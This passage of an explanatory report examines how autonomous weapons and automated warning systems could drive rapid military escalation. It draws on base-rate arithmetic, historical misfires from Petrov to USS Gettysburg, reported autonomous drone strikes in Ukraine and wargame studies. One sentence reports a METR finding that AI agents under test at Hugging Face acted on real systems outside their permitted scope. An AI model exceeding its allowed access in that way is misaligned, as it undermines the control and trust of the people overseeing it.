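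The military numbers here are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *k* for real forces, and it would change during a fight as losses mounted. The model also omits ammunition, range and pauses. An American destroyer has at most 96 vertical launch cells. If it opened a fight with one missile and its salvoes grew by 44 per cent every 30 seconds, it would have too few missiles left for its eleventh salvo, five minutes later. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes more than five minutes to cover 100 kilometres, so forces can trade salvoes every 30 seconds only if they are close together or respond to a launch without waiting for the impact. Crews may also pause to see what the last salvo achieved.

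More importantly for escalation control, the model also ignores thresholds. It counts only the amount of force, but escalation depends on which thresholds that force crosses. One shell that sinks a coastguard ship could start a war even if both sides' automatic responses then died away within a minute.

### Why most alarms in a crisis could be false

The model starts with an attack, but the first "attack" may be a detector's mistake. Suppose software watching a strait classifies 10,000 contacts, 10 of them hostile. If it catches 99 per cent of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will flag about 10 hostile contacts and 100 harmless ones, so roughly 90 per cent of its alarms will be false.

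The software will flag about 10 hostile craft and about 100 harmless ones (1 per cent of 9,990), so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be real. A system that fired on every alarm would attack about ten harmless craft for each hostile one.

Most alarms are false because attackers are rare, and a better detector only partly solves the problem. For even half the alarms to be real, the software would have to flag no more than one harmless craft in a thousand while still catching almost every attacker. Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before the software raises an alarm, but it will then miss more attacks or report them later.

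The same detector's alarms are far more reliable in open war. If 1,000 of the 10,000 contacts are hostile, it raises 990 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so about 92 per cent of its alarms are real. A navy that learned to trust its software in wartime, or in exercises with many simulated attackers, could therefore be badly misled if it kept the same settings in a tense peace. Fully automatic fire is most prone to error during such a peace, when a single mistaken shot could do most to start a war.

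A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose a camera operator reviews the 110 alarms and is also right 99 per cent of the time. About 10 real alarms and one false one would remain, so about nine in ten would be real. But if the camera picks up the same sun glint as the software, the operator may make the same error, and the second check would not help. Checking also takes time. Altmann and Sauer note that people who double-checked false warnings of nuclear attack in the Cold War usually had 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles and hours for bombers. With two swarms a few kilometres apart, people would have only seconds to check.

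More automation may not reduce the number of alarms either. According to *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research and advocacy group, Horowitz told a seminar that automated early warning could in theory identify threats faster and more reliably, but that brittle algorithms and the lack of human judgement could cause more false alarms. He was discussing nuclear warning, where real attacks are even rarer than in the strait, so the same error rates would make an even larger share of alarms false.

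### Pressure to strike first

Speed can also lead to war without any software error or automatic response, because leaders fear what would happen if they waited. In the earlier example of crisis stability, peace was worth 100, striking first 60 and being hit first 0, so waiting was better if the chance of attack was below 40 per cent.

Now suppose that attacks develop slowly enough for the victim to see them coming and save part of its force, so that being hit first is worth 40. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the chance of attack is below about 67 per cent. If weapons arrive too fast for the victim to respond, being hit first is worth nothing and the threshold drops back to 40 per cent. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50 per cent does better to wait in the first case and to strike in the second, although striking first is worth the same in both.

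At the NTI seminar, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can help a country win faster but can also make it lose faster, and he saw a potentially large risk to crisis stability from conventional uses of autonomy. A leader who thinks a war could be lost within hours has reason to attack early. The same leader may also delegate more authority to machines in advance, which would let them do more in response to a false alarm.

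Altmann and Sauer thought autonomous weapons would also make planned attacks more tempting. Uncrewed weapons don't put the attacker's soldiers at risk and can be cheap. In swarms they can strike from many directions at once, which makes them hard to stop. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated 103 small Perdix drones that flew in adaptive formation and made collective decisions, and two F/A-18 fighters had already released such drones in flight. Altmann and Sauer conceded that none of these features alone would be radically new, but argued that together they would strongly reward whoever attacked first.

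The pressure to use drones early depends on how the defender deploys them. Several hundred boats in one harbour, or a swarm inside a single mother ship, are a tempting target, so their owner has to use them before an enemy destroys them. The same boats spread across thirty small ports would be hard to destroy in one attack, so their owner could wait. Schelling favoured this kind of secure force. A theatre commander can therefore reduce the pressure considerably by choosing where to keep uncrewed forces, without changing their software.

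### Rival systems that have never met

Armed forces test their weapons against targets and against their own people playing the enemy, but they cannot test against the enemy's actual software, which the enemy keeps secret. Altmann and Sauer argued that nobody could rehearse how two hostile swarms would interact or foresee all the outcomes.

Suppose the uncrewed patrol boat in the strait has an instruction to point its fire-control radar at any craft that comes within 500 metres, so that its gun is ready. A rival's surveillance boat has an instruction to jam any fire-control radar that tracks it. The patrol boat has a second instruction to treat jamming from a craft within 500 metres as the start of an attack and to fire. Each instruction is defensible enough that a cautious review board might approve it, but together they turn a close approach into gunfire within a few seconds. Neither navy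 could have found the problem in testing, because each knew only its own boat's instructions.

The US requires autonomous weapons to be tested against an adaptive opponent, but this helps only if the testers correctly guess the instructions programmed into the rival's weapons. Even a correct guess may be out of date after the rival's next software update. If the two sides shared their instructions, testers would not have to guess, but each side would also learn how to defeat the other's weapons.

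The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that serious accidents are a normal product of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one part affects the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. Vuletić (2026) applied this theory to military AI in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, arguing that shared data and faster decisions tighten the coupling between domains, so that a small distortion in one data stream could spread to others before anyone noticed. For example, if a command network automatically passed the patrol boat's report of an "attack" to air-defence batteries, the batteries might go to higher readiness, which the rival's radar operators would see.

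Vuletić presents these as conceptual propositions and does not test them on data. Altmann and Sauer have stronger support because the booksellers and the flash crash are real cases of programs interacting in ways their owners did not foresee. But in both cases the programs interacted in a common market under known rules. Two navies' systems would share much less, so surprises would be more likely, but it is also less certain that the systems would react to each other at all.

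### A malfunction or an order?

When a patrol boat fires, the other side has to infer why. An admiral may have ordered it, a captain may have set the rules badly, a sensor may have failed, or a third party may have fed the boat false data. In the model, the victim's response factor depends on which explanation it believes. A government may respond with a protest if it is sure the boat malfunctioned, but with missiles if it suspects the shot was ordered.

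An explanation from the other side is of little use at that moment. A government whose boat misfired will say it was an accident, but so will one that attacked on purpose and wants time for a second strike. Even an honest government may not know the cause at once, because its engineers have to recover the boat's records and work out what the software did. That could take hours or days, while the rival's automatic systems need an answer within seconds and can't take an explanation into account unless somebody has programmed them to wait for one.

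Software faults also make it difficult to reassure a rival, because all boats that run the same version of a program share its faults. If a human gunner fires by mistake, the navy can remove the gunner, and the rival has little reason to fear that other gunners will do the same thing that night. If one of forty boats running the same software fires by mistake, the rival may reasonably treat all forty as dangerous until their owner disables or repairs them. If several fire by mistake under the same conditions, their fire will also look coordinated, as an ordered attack would.

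### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Trading programs can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times a minute, but a ship can fire each missile only once, and a drone's battery runs down. Limited ammunition and distance would usually stop a physical exchange long before it reached the figures in the last column of the table. The comparison with markets fits cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum much better, because software can repeat an attack and a jammer can keep transmitting while using up very little. Much of the harm from such attacks is reversible, but they could still blind sensors or cut links just when a commander most needed to tell a real attack from a false one. Short-range drone swarms fall in between, because they can react very quickly but only until the drones are used up.

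Market losses can also be easier to reverse than losses in war. Prices recovered within about 20 minutes of the five-second pause, but deaths in a naval clash would be permanent. The pause was possible because one exchange ran the E-mini market and could stop all trading there at once. Combat has no such central operator, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's essay acknowledges. If one side switches off its weapons alone, the other may take advantage.

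Commanders also have strong reasons to keep control. Altmann and Sauer accept that armed forces have an incentive to avoid full autonomy, because machines could destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene. They add that the escalation they describe would not occur against an opponent without autonomous weapons, which excludes many recent wars. Against a capable rival, however, competition may lead armed forces to abandon this restraint. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where people cannot react fast enough, such as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that it might have to reconsider if a rival proved more willing to trust its machines.

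The most important objection is that the danger depends on what the fast systems are allowed to do. A ship that automatically shoots down an incoming missile destroys a weapon but does nothing to whoever launched it, so its response factor, counted as force against the other side, is zero however quickly it fires. The danger returns when the system also fires back at the launcher. Altmann and Sauer observe that some advanced defensive systems can already target the source of incoming fire automatically. A commander can use the fastest possible interception and still require a human order for the return shot, unless the software links the two functions so closely that nobody can separate them.

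Fast shooting does not force political leaders to decide quickly either. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down. According to an article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Israel then struck the drone's base, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Each step went further than the last, so the product in the model was above 1. The article treats this as uncontrolled escalation, but leaders had chosen the Israeli strikes, and Russian intervention eventually calmed the exchange. People can evidently escalate without much help from machines, but in this case they left enough time between steps for an outside power to intervene. A run of 30-second exchanges would not leave enough time for that.

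Some accounts of flash war depend less on machine speed than they first appear to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) imagines a Taiwanese patrol boat colliding with a Chinese autonomous vessel in 2030. AI systems on each side classify the other's moves as hostile and recommend or trigger stronger ones, and within 48 hours the conflict reaches a limited nuclear exchange. Two days is long enough for leaders to hold telephone calls and cabinet meetings. If they failed to stop the escalation, it would be because they trusted the software's assessment of the enemy or felt they had no alternative. *Preventing a flash war* describes the same danger when a commander has minutes to act on a machine's warning and approves its advice as a formality. Requiring human approval does little good in that case, because the commander delays the response without judging whether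 it is right.

Purely automatic escalation is therefore most plausible as a local fight lasting a few minutes between forces that are already close together and have permission to fire back. It would probably stop when one side ran out of weapons or targets. By the time the two governments began to deliberate, a jammed radio link could have led to two sunken ships and a hundred deaths.

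## What happened when automated systems misjudged a threat or acted alone?

As far as anyone knows, no flash war has happened. But machines have given false warnings of attack, and crews relying on automated systems have shot down an airliner and several friendly aircraft. Official inquiries explain some of these cases in detail. People supervised the machines in nearly all of these cases, so the cases are better evidence of how operators and machines fail together than of how machines behave unsupervised.

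### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer in the bunker that received the data. His job was to tell his superiors what the signals meant, and he had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would warn the political leaders, who would have had at most half an hour before missiles from American silos landed.

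Petrov reported a malfunction. He later explained that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds resembled rocket exhaust to the satellites' sensors. Many of these details come from the memories of Petrov and his former commander.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the automated warning. That may overstate the danger, because several people above him would still have had to act while the radars showed no missiles. But they would have been deciding when tensions were high. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and some Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack.

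Petrov had a second source of evidence and a clear idea of what an attack should look like. His successors may find it harder to doubt a modern system. The same paper notes that engineers would have to train a machine-learning warning system on simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones.

### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

The American navy's worst mistaken shootdown came a year after the frigate USS *Stark* failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet. On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and said its pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian tanker. The attack gave American captains in the Gulf good reason to fear waiting too long to fire.

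On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian small boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system soon picked up the airliner's civilian identification code. But according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator also received a military code from a plane on the ground and wrongly attributed it to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defence accepted this because Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both kinds of code.

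A sailor checked the published flight schedule but didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the plane was late. Captain Will Rogers then heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

The crew then reported that the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter. The inquiry described in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* established that the aircraft was in fact flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the airliner nine miles away and killed all 290 people aboard. He had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

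Aegis had measured the aircraft's height and speed correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* noted that the correct data were on the ship's screens and that at least one other American ship nearby interpreted the same information properly. However, the crew had to compare successive altitude readings to see that the plane was climbing. A computer applying a simple test to its own data, such as "fast and descending", would not have fired. More automation might therefore have saved the airliner, unless the computer had also been programmed to treat the military code as proof that the plane was hostile.

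The United States apologised and offered compensation, while Iran accused it of acting deliberately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) rejected that charge. When the Pentagon approved the findings, it also withdrew an administrative censure, which probably did not help to persuade Iran.

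Iran nevertheless did not retaliate militarily. It had been fighting Iraq for almost eight years and was losing ground, and two weeks after the shootdown it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision, because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States would do almost anything to stop them from winning. An exhausted government may decide not to escalate even when it believes an accident was an attack, but a stronger state at the start of a crisis might choose differently.

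### Patriot batteries in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe signal, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

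The board traced the error to several earlier decisions. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles used anywhere in the world, not just the types Iraq might own. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see their headquarters' wider picture of the airspace.

On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 after a false classification. The lock set off a warning to the pilot, who took the radar for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. This is probably the closest real example of the chain of reactions that could draw two patrol boats into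 a fight. The exchange ended there because both crews belonged to the same armed forces and could quickly tell each other what had happened.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged, even a very small error rate was likely to produce a false target.

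The task force recommended that operators have a larger role in controlling the system. But the batteries appear to have destroyed nearly all the missiles they engaged, so switching the automation off would have risked letting more missiles through.

### Equipment failures aboard USS *Gettysburg*

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Earlier that night the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had launched drones and cruise missiles at the ships. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed the first jet seconds after its two crew ejected. The other passed a plane length or two behind the second jet.

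TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the navy's investigation, which came out a year later. The ship's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile. The friend-or-foe system had failed several times during the deployment, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions was also unreliable. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar, and the cruiser had limited its own radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that a helicopter could land.

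These faults made a friendly jet look like an unidentified one. A missing reply is some evidence that an aircraft is hostile only when the system works, because a broken system receives no reply from any aircraft. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that observers aboard the cruiser also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The investigators still blamed the captain, whose decision they considered wrong given everything he could have known. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short official account, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites poor joint training, cohesion and backup on the cruiser but does not mention the equipment. The ship had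 operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Equipment faults were also part of the problem. TWZ quotes a navy official who said that the friend-or-foe software problem extended well beyond the cruisers, and another who put the cost of correcting Aegis faults since the incident at more than $55 million.

People could have intervened, but not fast enough. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," yet by Seck's account the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The crew had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. A system that can fire again in seconds could do so well before an order that took five minutes.

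Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also bore some of the responsibility. He wrote in the report that he had not properly assessed how much risk had built up from faulty equipment and limited proficiency. He was better placed than the *Gettysburg*'s captain to compare ships and decide which of them should defend the airspace. The crew's reports of failures mattered as much to that decision as intelligence about the Houthis.

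### Two opposite errors in Kuwait

In the war with Iran, air defences in Kuwait missed an attack and shot down friendly aircraft within about a day. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone hit Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) summarises an army report, obtained by AP, which said that radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. The report did not blame anyone or recommend discipline.

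Shortly after 7 a.m. local time the next day, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM said that Kuwait had acknowledged the mistake and thanked Kuwaiti forces for their help. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that in September the Congressional Research Service still attributed all three losses to friendly fire.

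It is unclear what part automation played. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the early findings, reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. Newsbomb's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* noted that Reuters could not verify this. Newsbomb compared the incident with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and took it as a sign that air-defence systems had improved little. The comparison is weaker if a pilot fired the missiles, since the error may then have been mostly human.

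Air defenders who have just missed a real attack have a reason to fire sooner at the next unidentified contact. The attack on the *Stark* probably influenced how the *Vincennes* crew saw an approaching aircraft. There is no public evidence that the drone at Port Shuaiba affected the Kuwaiti decision. Still, a theatre commander should expect pressure to fire sooner after any missed attack and decide deliberately whether to change the criteria for firing.

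### Drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, disclosed a test that had reportedly taken place two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. Ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without human approval, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

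The evidence for deaths is weak. No operator watched the attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, people later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in drones that work. Later accounts were less cautious. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) stated that the swarm killed at least two combatants.

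An attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia is better documented. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station and killed three civilians. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) cites Ukrainian officers and forensic experts who said that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it chose its exact target, probably propane tanks. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in drones from this and other attacks, but no antennas that would have let an operator steer them. Ukrainian officials said they had also examined the code, which showed what the drone had been trained to attack.

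Reporters from The New York Times photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. This evidence supports the claim about the hardware, but the account of the software depends on officials from one side of the war. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) repeats the newspaper's findings and adds no separate evidence.

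The Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for an object and hit a wall on the way, so it apparently did not select people. The nearest precedent is also uncertain. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone.

Neither attack in Ukraine visibly changed the course of the war. According to Semafor, analysts thought the Zaporizhzhia attack crossed a dangerous threshold, but neither government is known to have treated it that way. Russia and Ukraine were already attacking each other with drones every day. A similar attack between two states that had not yet fought could have a much greater effect.

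In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on a cyberspace incident at the software company Hugging Face in which AI agents under test had acted on real systems outside their permitted scope.

### Where the errors came from

Of the shootdowns and alarms, four have a clear enough record to separate the machine's errors from those of its users.

| Case | The machine's error | People's error | Why it did not spread |
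|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Signalled launches that had not happened | None that mattered; Petrov doubted the signal | Nobody acted on the alarm |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Little; height and speed were correct | Linked a military code to an airliner and misread its height | Iran was exhausted and close to a ceasefire |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Accepted the classification with little other evidence | The victims were allies |
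| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Friend-or-foe system and data link failed | Did not know about the failure and fired | The victims were from the same navy |

Teaching crews to trust machines less would have helped the Patriot and *Gettysburg* crews, but the *Vincennes* crew would have done better to trust their instruments more. Operators need to know when a reading is reliable, which depends on timely fault reports and an independent second source. Experiments on trust in machines can test this more carefully than accident reports can.

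People also make the same mistake without automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he authorised fire, which wounded two of his own men. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting machines decide in close ground combat. He suggests that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as at high altitude and on the open ocean. That assumption is risky when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, since the *Vincennes*, Patriot and *Gettysburg* errors all happened in the air or at sea.

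The lack of escalation after these incidents is limited evidence that future errors would not escalate. The Tornado was British and the battery that shot it down was American, while the *Gettysburg* fired on its own side, so neither incident gave a state reason to retaliate. Only the *Vincennes* killed people from a hostile state. The drone losses in earlier crises are also a poor guide, because nobody was aboard.

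At least one false report widened a war. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported a torpedo attack, largely on the basis of radar and sonar contacts in bad weather. The commander at the scene soon expressed doubts, but President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours. Congress then passed a resolution that he later used to expand the war. Historians now generally agree that the attack never happened. The sensors and operators were only part of the cause. North Vietnamese boats had attacked one of the ships two days earlier, and officials in Washington were ready to believe that they had done so again.

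Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these cases, because armed forces rarely publish near misses and don't publish how many hours their automatic systems run without trouble. These cases became public because something went badly wrong or because a participant eventually talked. The Soviet alarm stayed secret until the 1990s. The navy withheld large parts of the *Gettysburg* report, and the public learned about the third targeted jet only a year after the event.

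The best-documented cases also involve crews who could, in principle, have held their fire. The drones in Ukraine had no such crew and left much less evidence. If an autonomous boat fired and then sank, investigators might have no operator to interview and no display to reconstruct, leaving only any records the boat had sent ashore before the link failed.

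## What do wargames show about drones, automation and AI advice in a crisis?

Real incidents involving autonomous weapons are too few and too varied to show how leaders would respond in the next crisis. Researchers therefore use wargames, in which players act as commanders or political leaders, read about an unfolding crisis and decide what to do. Researchers can run the same crisis several times and change one detail, such as whether anyone was aboard a lost aircraft, to see whether it alters the players' decisions. In some recent experiments, the players are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

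### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The contrast suggests that leaders show more restraint when the downed aircraft has no crew, but the two incidents also differed in other ways. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this idea with games that were identical except for the type of aircraft.

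He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as a US planning cell at a regional air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia was in a territorial dispute with an American ally. Katunian forces shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory, and the wreckage fell inside Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 plane and that its crew of four had died.

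None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed steps such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later drone flights, or a show of force near the border. Their members joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and an army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." Two of these teams also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

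Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for most statistical tests. Still, such a clean split is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they read, there was only a 1-in-35 chance that random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed aircraft.

The games could not show whether players were responding to the deaths or to Katunia attacking people at all. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. Some read that the pilot had died, and others read that the pilot had been captured or rescued. Even when the pilot survived, officers on average chose a harsher response than they did for a drone.

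Players on three of the four drone teams still said that a weak response could damage America's reputation, and one team threatened force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke harsher responses, especially from states with few drones. His players were Americans drafting military options, so the games are weaker evidence about political leaders or other countries. Losing a crew does not always lead a state to strike back. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack.

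### Room for restraint, or a temptation to take risks?

President Trump's decision not to bomb Iran over the loss of a drone in 2019 fits the first reading of these results, in which losing uncrewed systems leaves leaders room for restraint. The second reading is that drones create a moral hazard, economists' term for taking more risks when the consequences of failure are small. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that armed drones may make it politically easier to use force because they make it seem less risky.

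Lin-Greenberg accepts both readings. He argued in a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. In a separate game, he found that drones can also tempt the other side to use force, as players could be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation.

Whether drones make a wider clash more or less likely depends on the relative size of these effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crewed patrols lead to two incidents a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of growing into a wider clash. The chance of at least one wider clash in a year is then 19 per cent. If drones cut the chance per incident to 2 per cent, but both sides take more risks and the number of incidents rises to 20, the yearly chance rises to 33 per cent. With ten incidents, it would be about 18 per cent.

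Lin-Greenberg's main games provide evidence about how likely each incident is to escalate, but they cannot show how many more incidents drones would cause in a real strait. That number depends partly on how many patrols a theatre commander orders and how close they go to the rival's coast.

His scenario also covers only the side that loses a machine. If a rival sinks the uncrewed patrol boat, its owner has lost only equipment and may well hold back. But if the boat sinks a coastguard ship and kills sailors, the rival is in much the same position as the teams that lost a crew.

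### When machines and people share a battlefield

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by a RAND team led by Yuna Huh Wong, included a game set in a future East Asia. The United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance a regionally dominant China, and all the players had autonomous systems. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

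An article published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan recounts the game's moves. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. American and Japanese ships then exercised near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched.

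China then followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of the move, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

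Before the game, Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. She recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The sequence suggests how restraint and moral hazard can combine. China may have seen the cargo ship and the aircraft as low-risk targets because nobody was aboard, and the allies did tolerate some of these losses. But these attacks eventually led the allies to kill a crew.

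RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The moves described by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggest more clearly that misunderstanding was the cause. The Americans could not interpret a blockade that software had designed, and China misjudged how its opponents would respond to attacks on uncrewed targets. People, not software, appear to have decided to sink the submarine. The game is therefore better evidence that machines can confuse an opponent than that they can start a war within minutes.

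Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel to force the other driver to swerve. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes how Horowitz applied this idea to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If President Kennedy had programmed weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that ran his blockade, and had convinced Moscow of it, the threat might have been more believable, but he would have had no chance to reconsider an ambiguous case. Such a signal works only if the opponent notices and believes it, which is difficult when the opponent cannot see the setting.

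Wong's team also argued that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, because people can intervene and lost machines create less pressure to retaliate. They argued that it is most likely when these roles are reversed. In the game, the United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting to China, which largely chose when to escalate. A theatre commander who adopts the safer arrangement may also lose the initiative.

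These conclusions come from one game about systems that did not exist, so the machines' behaviour depended on what the designers and players imagined. According to a critique in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, wargames are normally run only a few times and with uncontrolled variables, which would be unacceptable in other sciences. Such games are more useful for finding problems than for estimating how likely they are. Wong cited Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. The one-ship blockade is something a planner might not have listed.

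### A misfire near Taiwan

Jacquelyn Schneider, whose survey work with Kreps compared cyber and conventional attacks, directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and has run games about AI and crisis escalation for several years. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024), which she co-wrote, describes one with 214 national security experts in 48 teams.

The teams played officials advising the American president in a fictional crisis in 2026. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, each team recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy (high or low) and its crew's training (much or little). In the second move, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon, regardless of their advice, and that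 a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. They then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

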